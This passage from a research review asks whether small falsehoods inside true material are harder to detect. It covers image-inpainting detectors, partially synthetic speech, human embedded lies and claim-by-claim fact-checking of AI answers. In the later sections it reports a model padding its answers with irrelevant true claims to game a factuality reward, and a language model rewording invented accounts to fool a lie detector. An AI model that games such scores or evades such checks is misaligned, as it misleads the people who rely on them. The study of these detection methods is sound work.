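| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |

The published figures imply false alarm rates between about 0.5% and 3% throughout. The detectors failed by passing edited pictures as genuine, an error a user would be unlikely to notice. Of the 16 systems in the study, those that did best on ordinary edits generally lost the most.

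One possible objection is that images mixing real and generated pixels are simply unfamiliar to the detectors. To test this, the researchers changed the edited region and its surroundings separately and measured how often Corvi2023 classified the result as fake.

| Edited region | Surroundings | Flagged as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1% |
| Original, compressed and rebuilt | Compressed and rebuilt | 91% |
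| Original | Compressed and rebuilt | 88% |
| Generated | Compressed and rebuilt | 89% |
| Generated | Original | 11% |

The second row is the clearest evidence. The detector flagged 91% of those photographs because they had gone through the encoder and decoder, even though they contained no generated content. Removing the generated content from an ordinary edit barely changed the rate, while restoring the surroundings cut it from 89% to 11%.

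Differences between editing tools fit the same explanation. Corvi2023's accuracy was 95% on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92% on edits by the later SDXL and 88% on edits by FLUX.1, which changes the rest of the image less than either. Accuracy was 55% on edits by a tool that works directly on pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Some ordinary editing programs also preserve the rest of the image, so detection can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

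### The size of the edit

These results don't refute the dilution view. The study also gives B-Free's detection rate for edits of different sizes.

| Share of picture edited | Ordinary edits | Surroundings restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

Edit size hardly affected the detection of ordinary edits, as one would expect if B-Free was responding to rebuilt pixels across the whole picture. When the real surroundings were restored, the detection rate rose steadily with edit size, as the dilution view predicts. The paper correctly argues that edit size can't explain the 44-point gap in the first row, because the generated region is identical in both columns. But this argument doesn't explain the rise from 51% to 99% in the last column.

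The paper also describes the 51% detection rate as chance. But B-Free wrongly flagged only about 3% of genuine photographs, and guessing at that rate would catch only about 3% of the edits. B-Free was therefore finding real evidence in about half of even the smallest edits.

### Showing the detector where to look

If small edits contain too little evidence, a detector should also fail when it is given only the edited region. The researchers tested five detectors on edited regions alone, and accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. The most accurate, built on the general-purpose image model CLIP, scored only 56% on whole pictures with restored surroundings. Corvi2023 scored 75% on the edited regions and 55% on the whole pictures.

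Training on the edited regions worked better still. A network trained on cut-out regions classified other cut-outs with 88.7% accuracy, while a network of the same design, trained and tested on whole pictures with restored surroundings, reached only 67.2%. Much of the evidence is therefore in the edited region, and judging the whole picture at once fails to use it.

However, somebody had to tell the detector which region to examine. Suppose it wrongly flags 11.3% of genuine regions, and a checker who doesn't know where to look tries 20 regions in each photograph. If the errors are independent, the checker will wrongly flag at least one region in 91% of honest photographs. A stricter threshold would prevent this but miss more edits, so the 88.7% overstates how well a detector could do when it has to search.

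### What retraining recovered

The researchers also trained four networks on edits with restored surroundings. The best reached 75.3% accuracy on new examples, and the others reached between 63% and 71%. When they trained the best network on ordinary edits instead, it scored 98.4% on those but 59.8% on edits with restored surroundings.

A badly placed threshold caused part of that failure. The network trained on ordinary edits had an AUROC of 0.825 on restored ones, so it usually scored them higher than genuine photographs, but not high enough to flag them. Retraining raised the AUROC only to 0.890, a smaller improvement than the jump in accuracy suggests.

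Retraining B-Free helped less with small edits. For edits covering up to 20% of the picture, restoring the surroundings had cut its detection rate from 96% to 56%, and retraining raised it only to 65%. The retrained detector reached only 61% on pictures from an editing model not seen in training. In the researchers' other experiments, ten times as much training data added about 7.5 points of accuracy. They conclude that detectors need not only more examples but also a different design, perhaps one that learns to judge each small patch.

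This study compares two kinds of edited picture. It doesn't compare edited pictures with wholly generated ones, so it can't show by itself which are harder to catch.

### Detectors trained on wholly generated pictures

Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, come closer to that comparison. They tested three detectors, trained only on genuine and wholly generated pictures, on about 337,000 edited pictures and 31,000 genuine ones. The detectors did little better than guessing when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, remained poor below about 20%, and did well above 50%. The best one matched its earlier score on wholly generated pictures when the edit covered about 65%.

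This looks like dilution, but the smallest edits also came from the newest generators. Edits by Firefly and the Flux models covered 5.5% of the picture on average, compared with 56.4% for four other tools. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 for those four tools and only 0.41 to 0.45 for Firefly and Flux. Dilution alone would pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. At 0.41, the detector usually gave edited pictures lower suspicion scores than genuine ones, so something besides the size of the edit must have affected the scores.

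Another of their results fits the Inpainting Exchange findings. In one collection, some tools had regenerated the entire picture to make a local change, altering every pixel even though the intended edit was often small. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.92 on uncompressed pictures of this kind, depending on the generator, compared with 0.69 for all the edits in the collection.

Pandolfini and colleagues resized each picture to fit the detector and judged it once, without examining smaller regions. In a picture shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, for example, an edit covering 4% is only about 45 pixels square. Their results therefore show how well these detectors perform on whole pictures, not how much searching smaller regions would improve detection.

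### People and edited photographs

The Inpainting Exchange researchers also asked 153 people in ten countries to judge whether pictures were real or AI-edited. Participants caught 63.8% of ordinary edits and 56.2% of edits with restored surroundings, and they wrongly flagged 28.4% of the genuine photographs.

The paper describes the 56.2% as close to guessing, but someone who flagged 28.4% of all pictures at random would catch only 28.4% of the edits. Averaged over equal numbers of genuine and edited pictures, participants' accuracy was 67.7% for ordinary edits and 63.9% for restored ones. The 63.9% is higher than the commercial services' accuracy of roughly 55% on restored edits, although the two tests may not have used the same pictures.

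People also seem to have noticed damage outside the edited region. When a picture included a face outside that region, restoring the original pixels around the edit reduced the detection rate from 70.6% to 55.1%. In indoor scenes without faces, the rate fell only from 57.9% to 57.3%. Compressing and rebuilding a photograph can visibly distort a face, and restoring the original pixels removes the distortion.

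### A short fake in a long recording

Many speech detectors analyse a recording in short slices and combine the results into one score. Suppose a ten-second recording contains a synthetic word lasting half a second. If the detector scores every synthetic slice 1 and every genuine slice 0, the average is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the recording passes, even though the detector scored every slice correctly. A scan for the highest-scoring half-second, like the earlier scan for adjacent false receipts, would have caught it.

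*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a developer's report on its own detector, gives unusually direct evidence of this effect. The test used LlamaPartialSpoof, a collection of genuine, wholly synthetic and mixed recordings. The detector flagged none of the 10,573 genuine ones.

| Synthetic share of the recording | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| 50% or more | 95.08% |
| 25–50% | 65.17% |
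| 10–25% | 26.73% |
| Under 10% | 4.00% |

The fakes it missed had a median score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what one would expect from the averaging example. The report recommends checking recordings segment by segment when the suspected change is a single phrase.

But even a diluted score can help distinguish fakes from genuine recordings. The table makes the detector look worse than it is because the threshold was so strict that the detector missed 18.5% of all the fakes. The report also gives an equal error rate of 5.61%, so a lower threshold would cut the misses to about 5.6% but would also wrongly flag about 5.6% of genuine recordings.

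The number of synthetic segments also matters. In *NE-PADD*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped mixed recordings by how many synthetic segments they contained, from one to ten, then trained and tested a detector on each group. The error rate fell as the number of segments rose. The groups were small and each detector learned from different recordings, so the number of segments may not be the only cause. Very short segments remained hard to find. The study included no wholly synthetic recordings for comparison.

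### Finding the joins first

Detectors that look for the joins before judging the speech recover much of what averaging loses. The method by Rimon and colleagues predicts where a recording switches between genuine and synthetic speech, cuts it there, and judges each piece separately. Its equal error rate was 6.55% for 20-millisecond slices and 3.86% for 0.64-second slices. When the researchers gave it the true positions of the joins, the rate for 20-millisecond slices fell to 2.78%. More than half of the error for those slices therefore came from misplacing the joins rather than from failing to recognise synthetic speech.

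Those figures come from PartialSpoof, the collection of mixed recordings described earlier. *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech* (2025) shows in its inventory of such collections that PartialSpoof contains no wholly synthetic recordings, so a test that uses it alone can't show whether mixed recordings are harder to detect than fabricated ones.

Comparing results across collections can also mislead. In *WeDefense*, Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on PartialSpoof and a similar one on ASVspoof5, which lacks PartialSpoof's deliberate mixtures of real and synthetic speech. The equal error rates on whole recordings were as follows.

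| Trained on | Tested on PartialSpoof | Tested on ASVspoof5 |
|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| ASVspoof5 | 20.2% | 8.1% |

Much of the 20.2% may reflect other differences between the two collections instead of the mixing. They have different speakers and speech generators, and ASVspoof5 includes deliberate attacks on detectors. The detector trained on mixed speech did even worse when tested on the other collection, so the first column alone is not enough to show that training on wholly synthetic speech leaves a detector unable to catch mixed speech.

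Training can add to the problem. To save time, developers often train detectors on excerpts of a few seconds. An excerpt from a mixed recording may contain only genuine speech but still carry the label "fake", so the detector learns from incorrect labels. *Partially Edited Audio*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of training data matters more than the design of the detector for detecting mixed speech.

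### Synthesis or merely editing

A detector that has learned to find joins may be responding to the editing rather than the synthetic speech. *WeDefense* analyzed which parts of a recording influenced one detector and found that the joins contributed more to its decisions than the synthetic speech did. As with photographs, honest edits also leave joins, for example when someone cuts a mistake from a podcast.

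Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, tested whether a detector responds to synthetic speech or to editing. They inserted 0.4 seconds of speech in the same speaker's voice, either genuine or synthetic, into genuine recordings. The detector, which judged 20-millisecond slices, had a false alarm rate of 2.9% on unedited speech and 25.6% on recordings with genuine inserts, so it was reacting to editing. But it also caught 91% of the synthetic slices, whereas a detector that reacted only to joins should have flagged both kinds of insert at similar rates.

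Su and colleagues then retrained the detector on examples that included both kinds of insert. False alarms on the genuine inserts fell to 5.5%, but the detector missed 22.3% of synthetic slices, up from 9.0%. This suggests that it had previously caught some synthetic slices by relying on the joins.

The trade-off depends on the threshold, though. At a stricter setting, which allowed a false alarm rate of only 1% on the development recordings, retraining removed most of the extra false alarms caused by genuine inserts, and misses barely changed, from 33.9% to 35.0%. Retraining also made the detector better at ranking synthetic inserts above genuine ones, raising the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.935. So the detector became better at telling synthesis from editing, but a trade-off remained at some thresholds.

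Their detectors also did much worse on recordings from other collections, where the equal error rate for slices was mostly around 40%, compared with about 10% on PartialSpoof. A developer who tested only on PartialSpoof would not discover this.

### Edits without an obvious join

Newer speech editors generate the new word to fit the sounds on either side instead of pasting it in, and some rebuild the entire recording in the process, as image editors do. Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, made a collection of such edits in clips of about six to eight seconds, typically changing one word or name. They also put genuine recordings through the rebuilding step without changing any words, much like the photographs that went through an encoder and decoder unedited.

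Their best detector separated untouched recordings from seamless edits with 99.6% accuracy. Like the image detectors, it had learned to recognise rebuilding, so its accuracy dropped to 52.8%, close to guessing, when the genuine recordings had also been rebuilt.

Retraining worked far better for recordings than for photographs. When the researchers retrained the detector with rebuilt genuine recordings as the honest examples, its accuracy rose to 99.3%. The same detector scored 98.8% when the genuine recordings were untouched, and 91.7% on ordinary cut-and-paste edits. A single synthetic word therefore contained enough evidence for detection once the training examples removed the shortcut. But the detector still performed poorly on edits from two systems absent from its training data, and the study included no wholly synthetic recordings.

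Whether rebuilt but otherwise unchanged speech counts as false depends on why someone is checking it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that one user may need to know which parts preserve the original signal, while another may only want to know which words somebody changed. A court checking a disputed confession might need to know both, and a detector trained to identify one may get the other wrong.

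### Listeners and forensic examiners

Complete fabrications aren't easy for people to catch either. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which people without special training averaged 55.5% accuracy at detecting deepfakes in general, not only speech.

Malinka and colleagues tested two practising forensic voice examiners on wholly synthetic and mixed speech. Each recording had four sentences, and in the mixed recordings one sentence was synthetic. The examiners detected synthetic sentences at the following rates.

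| Speech generator | Language | Wholly synthetic recordings | Mixed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS (2022) | English | 94% | 94% |
| YourTTS (2022) | Czech | 84% | 100% |
| ElevenLabs (2024) | English | 65% | 39% |
| ElevenLabs (2024) | Czech | 63% | 63% |

Mixed speech was harder in only one of the four comparisons, where the 39% represents 7 correct answers out of 18. Changing the generator made a more consistent difference than mixing did. The examiners' detections also came with false alarms. In Czech, they correctly identified only 66% of the sentences in wholly genuine recordings, and one of them labelled most of those sentences synthetic.

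In a companion study, 82 ordinary listeners heard the same English recordings. For ElevenLabs speech, their F1 score was 0.48 on wholly synthetic recordings and 0.29 on mixed ones. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a wholly synthetic recording contains no genuine sentences that a listener could wrongly flag.

One examiner then analysed the 20 Czech recordings with the usual forensic software, knowing that some might be synthetic. The software compares a recording with a known sample of the speaker's voice and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if both voices were the same person's than if they were different people's. The ratios ranged from 3.1 to 388 for genuine recordings and from 6.6 to 85.7 for mixed ElevenLabs recordings, so none of the mixed recordings stood out. The wholly synthetic ElevenLabs recordings scored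 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002.

In the final conclusions, the examiner did not raise possible synthesis for three of the four mixed ElevenLabs recordings and two of the four wholly synthetic ones. A difference of one recording is weak evidence that mixing matters. Three-quarters of each mixed recording was the speaker's own voice, which would tend to raise its ratio. But a good clone with no genuine speech could also get a high ratio, because the software tests whether the voice matches and not whether a human produced it.

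Listening to short sections of the audio helped in one case. A mixed YourTTS recording had a ratio of 215, which strongly favoured the same speaker, but the examiner flagged it after noticing something wrong between 13 and 17 seconds.

### How much of the gap is training

For speech, most of the gap between detecting mixed and wholly synthetic recordings disappears when the training and test recordings are similar. In the 2022 PartialSpoof comparison, training detectors on mixed speech made mixed recordings at least as easy to catch as wholly synthetic ones, so short fakes are not always too faint to detect. Detectors still make large errors on unfamiliar collections, but this happens with wholly synthetic speech as well.

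For photographs, retraining has recovered much less, only about a quarter of B-Free's loss on small edits. A detector can judge many of the edited regions correctly when given them alone, so the remaining loss isn't necessarily due to a lack of evidence. But a small edit gives a checker more places to search and more chances of a false alarm, a problem that doesn't arise when the whole picture is fake. Better local detectors could reduce that problem, but existing tests don't show by how much.

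## Are human lies harder to detect inside true accounts?

Detectors for pictures and recordings look for traces of the software that made the false part. A person who lies leaves no such trace, so psychologists compare what liars and honest people say. Most of the verbal cues they use are based on the idea that people describe remembered events differently from invented ones. Someone who went to a dinner can describe who sat where and what the room sounded like. She may also mention complications, such as missing the bus, and facts that an investigator could check, such as a card payment.

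These cues are useful but weak. *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements* (Verigin, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which true accounts were, on average, 0.55 standard deviations more detailed than false ones. If the amount of detail in each group follows a bell curve, a random true account is more detailed than a random false one only about 65% of the time.

### Why embedding should help liars

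An embedded lie is a false part of an otherwise true account. In one of Verigin's examples, an arsonist claims he was at the gym when the fire started. He describes a real visit and lies only about when it happened. Because he remembers the visit, his account can be as detailed as an honest one. In another example, a burglar describes most of his day truthfully and invents only the hours of the burglary. He has no memory of the invented events, but he may add detail to them to match the rest of his account.

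Liars seem to like embedding lies in true accounts. In two experiments that Verigin describes, 67% and 86% of liars based their story on something they had experienced. In her own survey of 194 people, those who considered themselves good liars named embedding as their most common strategy. Researchers, however, have mostly studied fabrication. According to *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), 64% of the reports it reviewed on automated lie detection did so.

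### The same event, told truthfully and with lies

Loconte and Kleinberg collected their accounts to fill this gap. They gave 1,042 people a list of 11 kinds of event and assigned each person one they had experienced in the past two years, but about 19% had experienced none and chose another memorable event. Everyone wrote a true account and a deceptive one, and half wrote the true one first. In the deceptive account, they had to change the story to gain some advantage but could not switch to an invented event. They then marked their lies and rated how central each one was.

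Lies made up about a third of the typical deceptive account and mostly drew on the writer's own past, as the theory predicts. Loconte and Kleinberg trained a language model, Llama-3-8B, to distinguish the two versions, and it was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found only minimal differences between the versions in the kinds of words people used, common word sequences and measures based on theories of lying.

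Such differences can be small even when nobody embeds lies in a true account. Loconte (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, reports an earlier comparison of true and false accounts of memories. The true accounts scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a computer measure of detail, 0.20 higher on details of time and 0.09 higher on details of place.

### Why 64% is hard to compare with earlier results

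Earlier programs had accuracies of about 70% to 90%. Loconte's examples include 71% for opinions, 72% for statements in court and 90% for fake reviews. The comparison doesn't establish that embedding explains the drop to 64%, because a short hotel review differs from a long account of a personal experience, and inventing an opinion differs from changing parts of a memory.

The experiments also differ in design. In many, one group tells the truth and another lies, so a program can benefit from other differences between the groups, such as what they write about. Loconte and Kleinberg had each person describe the same event twice, which removes much of that help. Their program might have scored well below 90% even on wholly invented accounts.

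*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat closer comparison. A language model trained on an older collection of true and invented personal stories told them apart with 78% accuracy. If the two kinds of story form overlapping bell curves, that accuracy puts them about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If only a third of each false story were false and the gap shrank in proportion, accuracy would fall to about 60%, slightly below the 64% that Loconte and Kleinberg found. The smaller share of false material could therefore explain the whole drop. But the invented stories in the older collection were written by people working from a summary of somebody else's experience, so the two results still differ in more than the false share.

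### The same lie in true and false surroundings

Verigin, Meijer and Vrij tested embedding more directly in *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality*. They asked 111 people to imagine being suspects in a burglary and to give an interviewer an alibi for a whole day. A third told the truth, a third lied only about the period from 1 pm to 3 pm, when the burglary took place, and the rest had to invent the whole day. For those two hours, the researchers gave both groups of liars activities that truth-tellers had actually done, so the groups described similar things.

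Verigin's thesis gives the average number of details about places, times and perceptions.

| Group | Details about 1–3 pm | Details about the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| Embedded liars | 15.2 | 51.7 |
| Complete liars | 14.2 | 41.4 |

For the two hours in question, lies embedded in true accounts were barely more detailed than lies in entirely false ones, and both were less detailed than the truth. The two kinds of lie also didn't differ significantly in clarity and plausibility or in the number of checkable facts. Verigin concludes that methods based on these cues may still work when a lie is embedded in a true account.

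That conclusion holds only if the investigator knows which two hours to examine. Across the whole day, complete liars gave 15.1 fewer details than truth-tellers (about 0.67 standard deviations), but embedded liars gave only 4.8 fewer (about 0.18). Ranking people by the number of details in their whole account would give an AUROC of roughly 0.68 for complete lies and 0.55 for embedded ones. Ranking them by the two hours alone would give about 0.68 and 0.65.

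This is close to what dilution predicts. About 29% of the embedded liars' details concerned the false two hours, and their gap across the whole day was 32% as large as the complete liars' gap. But with only 37 people in each group, the close match could be luck.

The groups were also too small to rule out that embedding improved the lies themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of lie runs from about 3 fewer details in embedded lies to about 5 more. Five more details would be most of the gap between complete liars and truth-tellers.

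The experiment also resembles the burglar's case more than the arsonist's. The researchers chose the false activity and checked that the liar hadn't done it on or around that day, which made it harder to retell a real memory under a false date. Verigin describes an earlier experiment in which one method of scoring verbal cues still worked when liars used past experiences, but less well than when they invented their stories.

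### When true surroundings made lies more detailed

A related experiment suggests that lies can be more detailed when they are embedded in a partly true account. In *The interaction of truthful and deceptive information*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues had 144 people give a statement in two parts, each either true or false. When the second part was a lie, it contained an average of 30.1 details if the first part was true and 21.6 if the first part was also a lie. When the first part was a lie, it contained an average of 33.0 details if the second part was true and 25.4 if the second part was also a lie.

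People who told one truth and one lie had just done one of the two tasks they described, so they could borrow details from it. Those who lied about both may have had no comparable recent experience to use. In the alibi experiment, even complete liars could draw on their own ordinary days, and they admitted that their accounts contained some truth. This might explain why the results differ, but Verigin hadn't planned these comparisons of lies in advance, so they need repeating.

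People in this experiment also gave less detail in the first part when they knew a lie would follow. A liar can therefore hide the contrast by adding detail to the lie or leaving detail out of the truth.

### Using the true part as a baseline

The true parts of an account could help a lie detector, just as the genuine receipts helped the program that scored expense reports. Some people naturally give much more detail than others, so an investigator might do better by comparing the suspicious two hours with the rest of the same person's day.

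Verigin tested this with 148 readers. Each read one transcript from the alibi experiment, either entirely true or with an embedded lie, and judged only the highlighted period from 1 pm to 3 pm. Half were also told that other evidence had confirmed the rest of the day, and were asked to compare the highlighted period with it. These readers were right 55% of the time, and the others 51%. Overall, readers caught 66% of the lies but also judged 59% of the true periods to be lies.

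The four-point difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 20, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. When readers rated the same periods on a seven-point scale, those who had the baseline did slightly better, but the evidence was inconclusive.

The comparison might fail because people may have much more to say about a trip to the zoo than about an afternoon of laundry, even when both accounts are true. Comparing periods corrects for how a person talks but not for what they did in each period. Verigin suggests asking about the same event twice in different ways, for example by having the person retell it in reverse order.

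The transcripts may still have contained useful evidence. About 38% of truth-tellers' details were about the two hours, compared with 29% of embedded liars' details, but the readers apparently couldn't make much use of that difference. They saw no wholly invented accounts, so the study doesn't show whether those would have been easier to judge.

### Complications in partly false stories

In *Cues to deception*, Caso and colleagues (2023) interviewed 78 Italian students about an unusual event from the past year. A third told the truth, a third lied about either the morning or the afternoon, and a third lied about everything. Afterwards, the students estimated how much they had lied.

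| Group | Self-rated amount of lying | Average number of complications |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers | 2% | 8.3 |
| Embedders | 48% | 6.5 |
| Outright liars | 75% | 5.0 |

Truth-tellers mentioned more complications than outright liars by 0.72 standard deviations, and more than embedders, who placed their lies inside true accounts, by 0.40. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The averages fall in the order that dilution predicts, but the difference between embedders and outright liars was not significant, so this doesn't prove that embedded lies are harder to detect.

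The amount of lying may not be the only cause, since embedders also said they had put more effort into preparing for the interview than outright liars, with average ratings of 70 and 54 out of 100. Two other supposed signs of lying, giving general knowledge in place of personal detail and making excuses for not remembering, didn't distinguish any of the groups.

### Rewriting a false account

A liar may not need real memories to sound truthful. In an October 2026 paper, Pfründer and colleagues asked people and a language model to reword accounts, keeping their meaning, so that a lie-detection program would change its verdict. People succeeded about half the time, whether they were trying to make invented accounts look true or true accounts look false. The language model was far more successful at making invented accounts look true but rarely managed the reverse.

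The rewriting changed the wording of the accounts but left the same amount of truth in them. So a wholly invented account can also escape a program that judges only wording, which reduces the advantage of embedding lies in true accounts. Including real events could still help a liar if an investigator checks names and payments. The rewriters also saw the program's score after each attempt, which most liars wouldn't.

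### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments varies how much of an account is false, from none of it to all of it, while keeping the people and events the same. Pooling existing data wouldn't solve this, even with the standardised collections in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026), because a difference between two collections could come from their writers or topics.

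Researchers would first need to know what really happened. In a study that Loconte describes, people wrote about their friends and then marked the false parts. Those told to lie marked 37% of their text as false, but those told to be honest still marked 29%. Verigin suggests having volunteers wear video cameras for a few days so researchers can check their accounts against the recordings.

Each volunteer could then describe the same day to several interviewers, lying about none, one, two, three or all four parts of it. The order should vary, because people get better at telling a story with practice. Some lies should reuse real memories and others be entirely invented. Different judges would rate each version, both as a whole and part by part. The experiment would also have to be large. To detect a gap as small as the one in Verigin's whole-day accounts (0.18 standard deviations), a study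 with separate groups would need more than 450 people per group, though comparing each volunteer's own versions should reduce that number.

If true material only dilutes the false parts, judges should become less accurate about the whole day as the false share falls, but stay equally accurate about each false part. If true surroundings make a lie more convincing, the false parts should become harder to spot as the volunteer tells more of the truth. If the true parts are a useful baseline, judges who can compare parts should identify the false ones more accurately in mixed accounts than in wholly false ones.

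## Can checks on AI answers catch a few falsehoods among many truths?

An investigator who hears a mostly true story can study the words and look for outside evidence, but can't see what the speaker believes. Someone checking an AI's answer can use a program to compare every sentence with a library of documents, or examine the model's activations as it writes. Many falsehoods in AI answers are mistakes rather than deception. This distinction doesn't affect checks against the facts, but it matters for probes that try to detect whether a model believes what it writes.

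### Scores of overall resemblance

One check that takes little computation measures how closely a description resembles the thing it describes. CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors, and it is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) found in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* that adding a wrong detail to a correct caption often raises its match with the picture, when it should lower it. For example, suppose the picture and each caption were represented by a list of only three numbers, standing for dog, street and skateboard. A picture of a dog standing in a street is (1, 1, 0). The caption "a dog" is (1, 0, 0), which gives a match of 0.71. The caption "a dog on a skateboard" might be (1,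 1, 1), because skateboards usually appear in streets, and its match is 0.82. The false caption scores higher because it gains more from the street than it loses from the skateboard. Real lists have hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings.

Kargi and colleagues made 1,437 comparisons by adding one plausible but wrong detail to a short, correct description, and checked each by hand. For a photograph of elephants near a log, CLIP scored "log and zebras" higher than "log". On the main set of 509 comparisons, the models scored the correct description higher at the following rates, where guessing would give 50%.

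| Model | All comparisons | Wrong object or attribute added | Wrong relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

CLIP learned to match pictures with whole captions, so it seldom had to detect that one part was wrong. NegCLIP's training added whole captions with errors. Kargi and colleagues trained CS-CLIP to score each correct part of a caption above a slightly altered version, such as "brown horse" above "white horse", and this helped much more than NegCLIP's method.

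The false caption was also longer, so CLIP may have scored it higher partly because it contained more detail, whether true or false. The test shows that a resemblance score can miss a false insertion, but because no caption was wholly false, it doesn't show that the score would catch a complete fabrication more often.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim-by-claim fact-checking avoids this problem by judging each part separately. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compare several versions, which mostly follow the same steps:

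1. **Splitting.** A language model breaks the answer into short claims. "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes.
2. **Retrieval.** The program looks for evidence on each claim. One method, VeriScore, collects ten web search results per claim.
3. **Verdict.** A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The answer's score is the share of its claims that have support.

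Suppose someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI whether she can also take ibuprofen. The answer makes 50 claims. It correctly describes what both drugs do, but gives the wrong year for ibuprofen's introduction and wrongly says the two are safe together. If the score is the share of claims that are true, this answer gets 48/50, or 96%, the same as an answer with the right advice and two wrong dates.

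Adding true claims raises the score further. With 50 more facts about the history of painkillers, the dangerous answer would score 98%. Amatya and colleagues found such padding in a model that had been rewarded for supported claims whether or not they were relevant. Of the biographies the model wrote, 36% contained irrelevant claims. When the researchers ignored irrelevant claims, scores fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

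### Giving important claims more weight

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label the claims that are vital to answering the question. If five of the 50 claims about the drugs are vital and the false safety claim is one of them, an answer scored only on its vital claims gets 80%. A stricter rule rejects any answer with a false vital claim.

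The researchers also tried milder weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least, but these make little difference. In the example, the weights would run from 50 down to 1, so a false top claim would remove 50/1,275 of the score, or 3.9 points instead of 2.

To test their measures, the researchers took AI answers to 6,733 questions and had a model falsify or remove the most important fact in each. One altered answer said Geronimo was a leader of the Sioux, when he was an Apache leader. The results for questions with a single correct answer were as follows.

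| Measure | Original answers | Key fact false | Key fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims with support | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Share of vital claims with support | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Answers flagged for a false vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

The ordinary score fell by only six points when the key fact was false. The strict rule caught almost 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of the flagged originals may contain real errors, because an AI wrote them. The strict rule was worse at telling the two apart for open-ended requests, such as a biography, because those answers have no single key fact. It flagged 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals.

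None of the measures in the table detected a missing fact, because every claim that remained was as true as before. To catch omissions, a checker needs a list of facts that a good answer should include. With such a list, Wanner and colleagues flagged 68% of the answers with a missing key fact, but also 54% of the original answers.

### How often one bad claim spoils a report

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors accumulate in realistic documents. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 investment memos from official company filings, and a program compared the memos' 77,272 claims with the same filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers checked 200 of these contradictions and confirmed 94%.

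The errors in memos by OpenAI's Codex came in clusters. If each claim had the same independent chance of being wrong, about 68% of its memos would have contained an error, but only 37% did, and those had three errors on average. For DeepSeek's model, the same calculation gives about 43%, close to the actual 40%. One of Codex's memos on Home Depot stated in three sections that the company had not disclosed a sales figure, although the earnings release gave it.

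Rejecting a document whenever a checker flags one claim multiplies false alarms, as does searching a photograph region by region. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 39% of answers containing 50 claims that were all true.

True detail can hide false claims, but it can also make a correct answer look wrong when a model judges the whole answer at once. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), an AI judge flagged hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, in 73 of 138 answers that two people had found free of them. After another model cut the answers down to their core content, the judge flagged only 32.

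### What splitting loses

Breaking a text into claims can also discard the falsehood before anyone checks it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Amy's partner Mike is violent, Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with another man, John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence. Every event in the retelling is real and only the order is false, so a list of separate events leaves out the false part.

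The researchers made 1,303 sets of such stories from summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, shuffled them and wrote a smooth account in the new order. FactScore, a widely used method that checks claims one by one, did no better than guessing at telling these accounts from the accurate summaries (AUROC 0.50). The same language model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.64 when it judged the whole text instead. It scored 0.69 on heavily shuffled stories and 0.59 on lightly shuffled ones.

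Newer models may be better at judging the whole text, but even a better model can't recover the order of events from claims that leave it out. Zheng and colleagues' method adds a joint check of that order, and it outperformed the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

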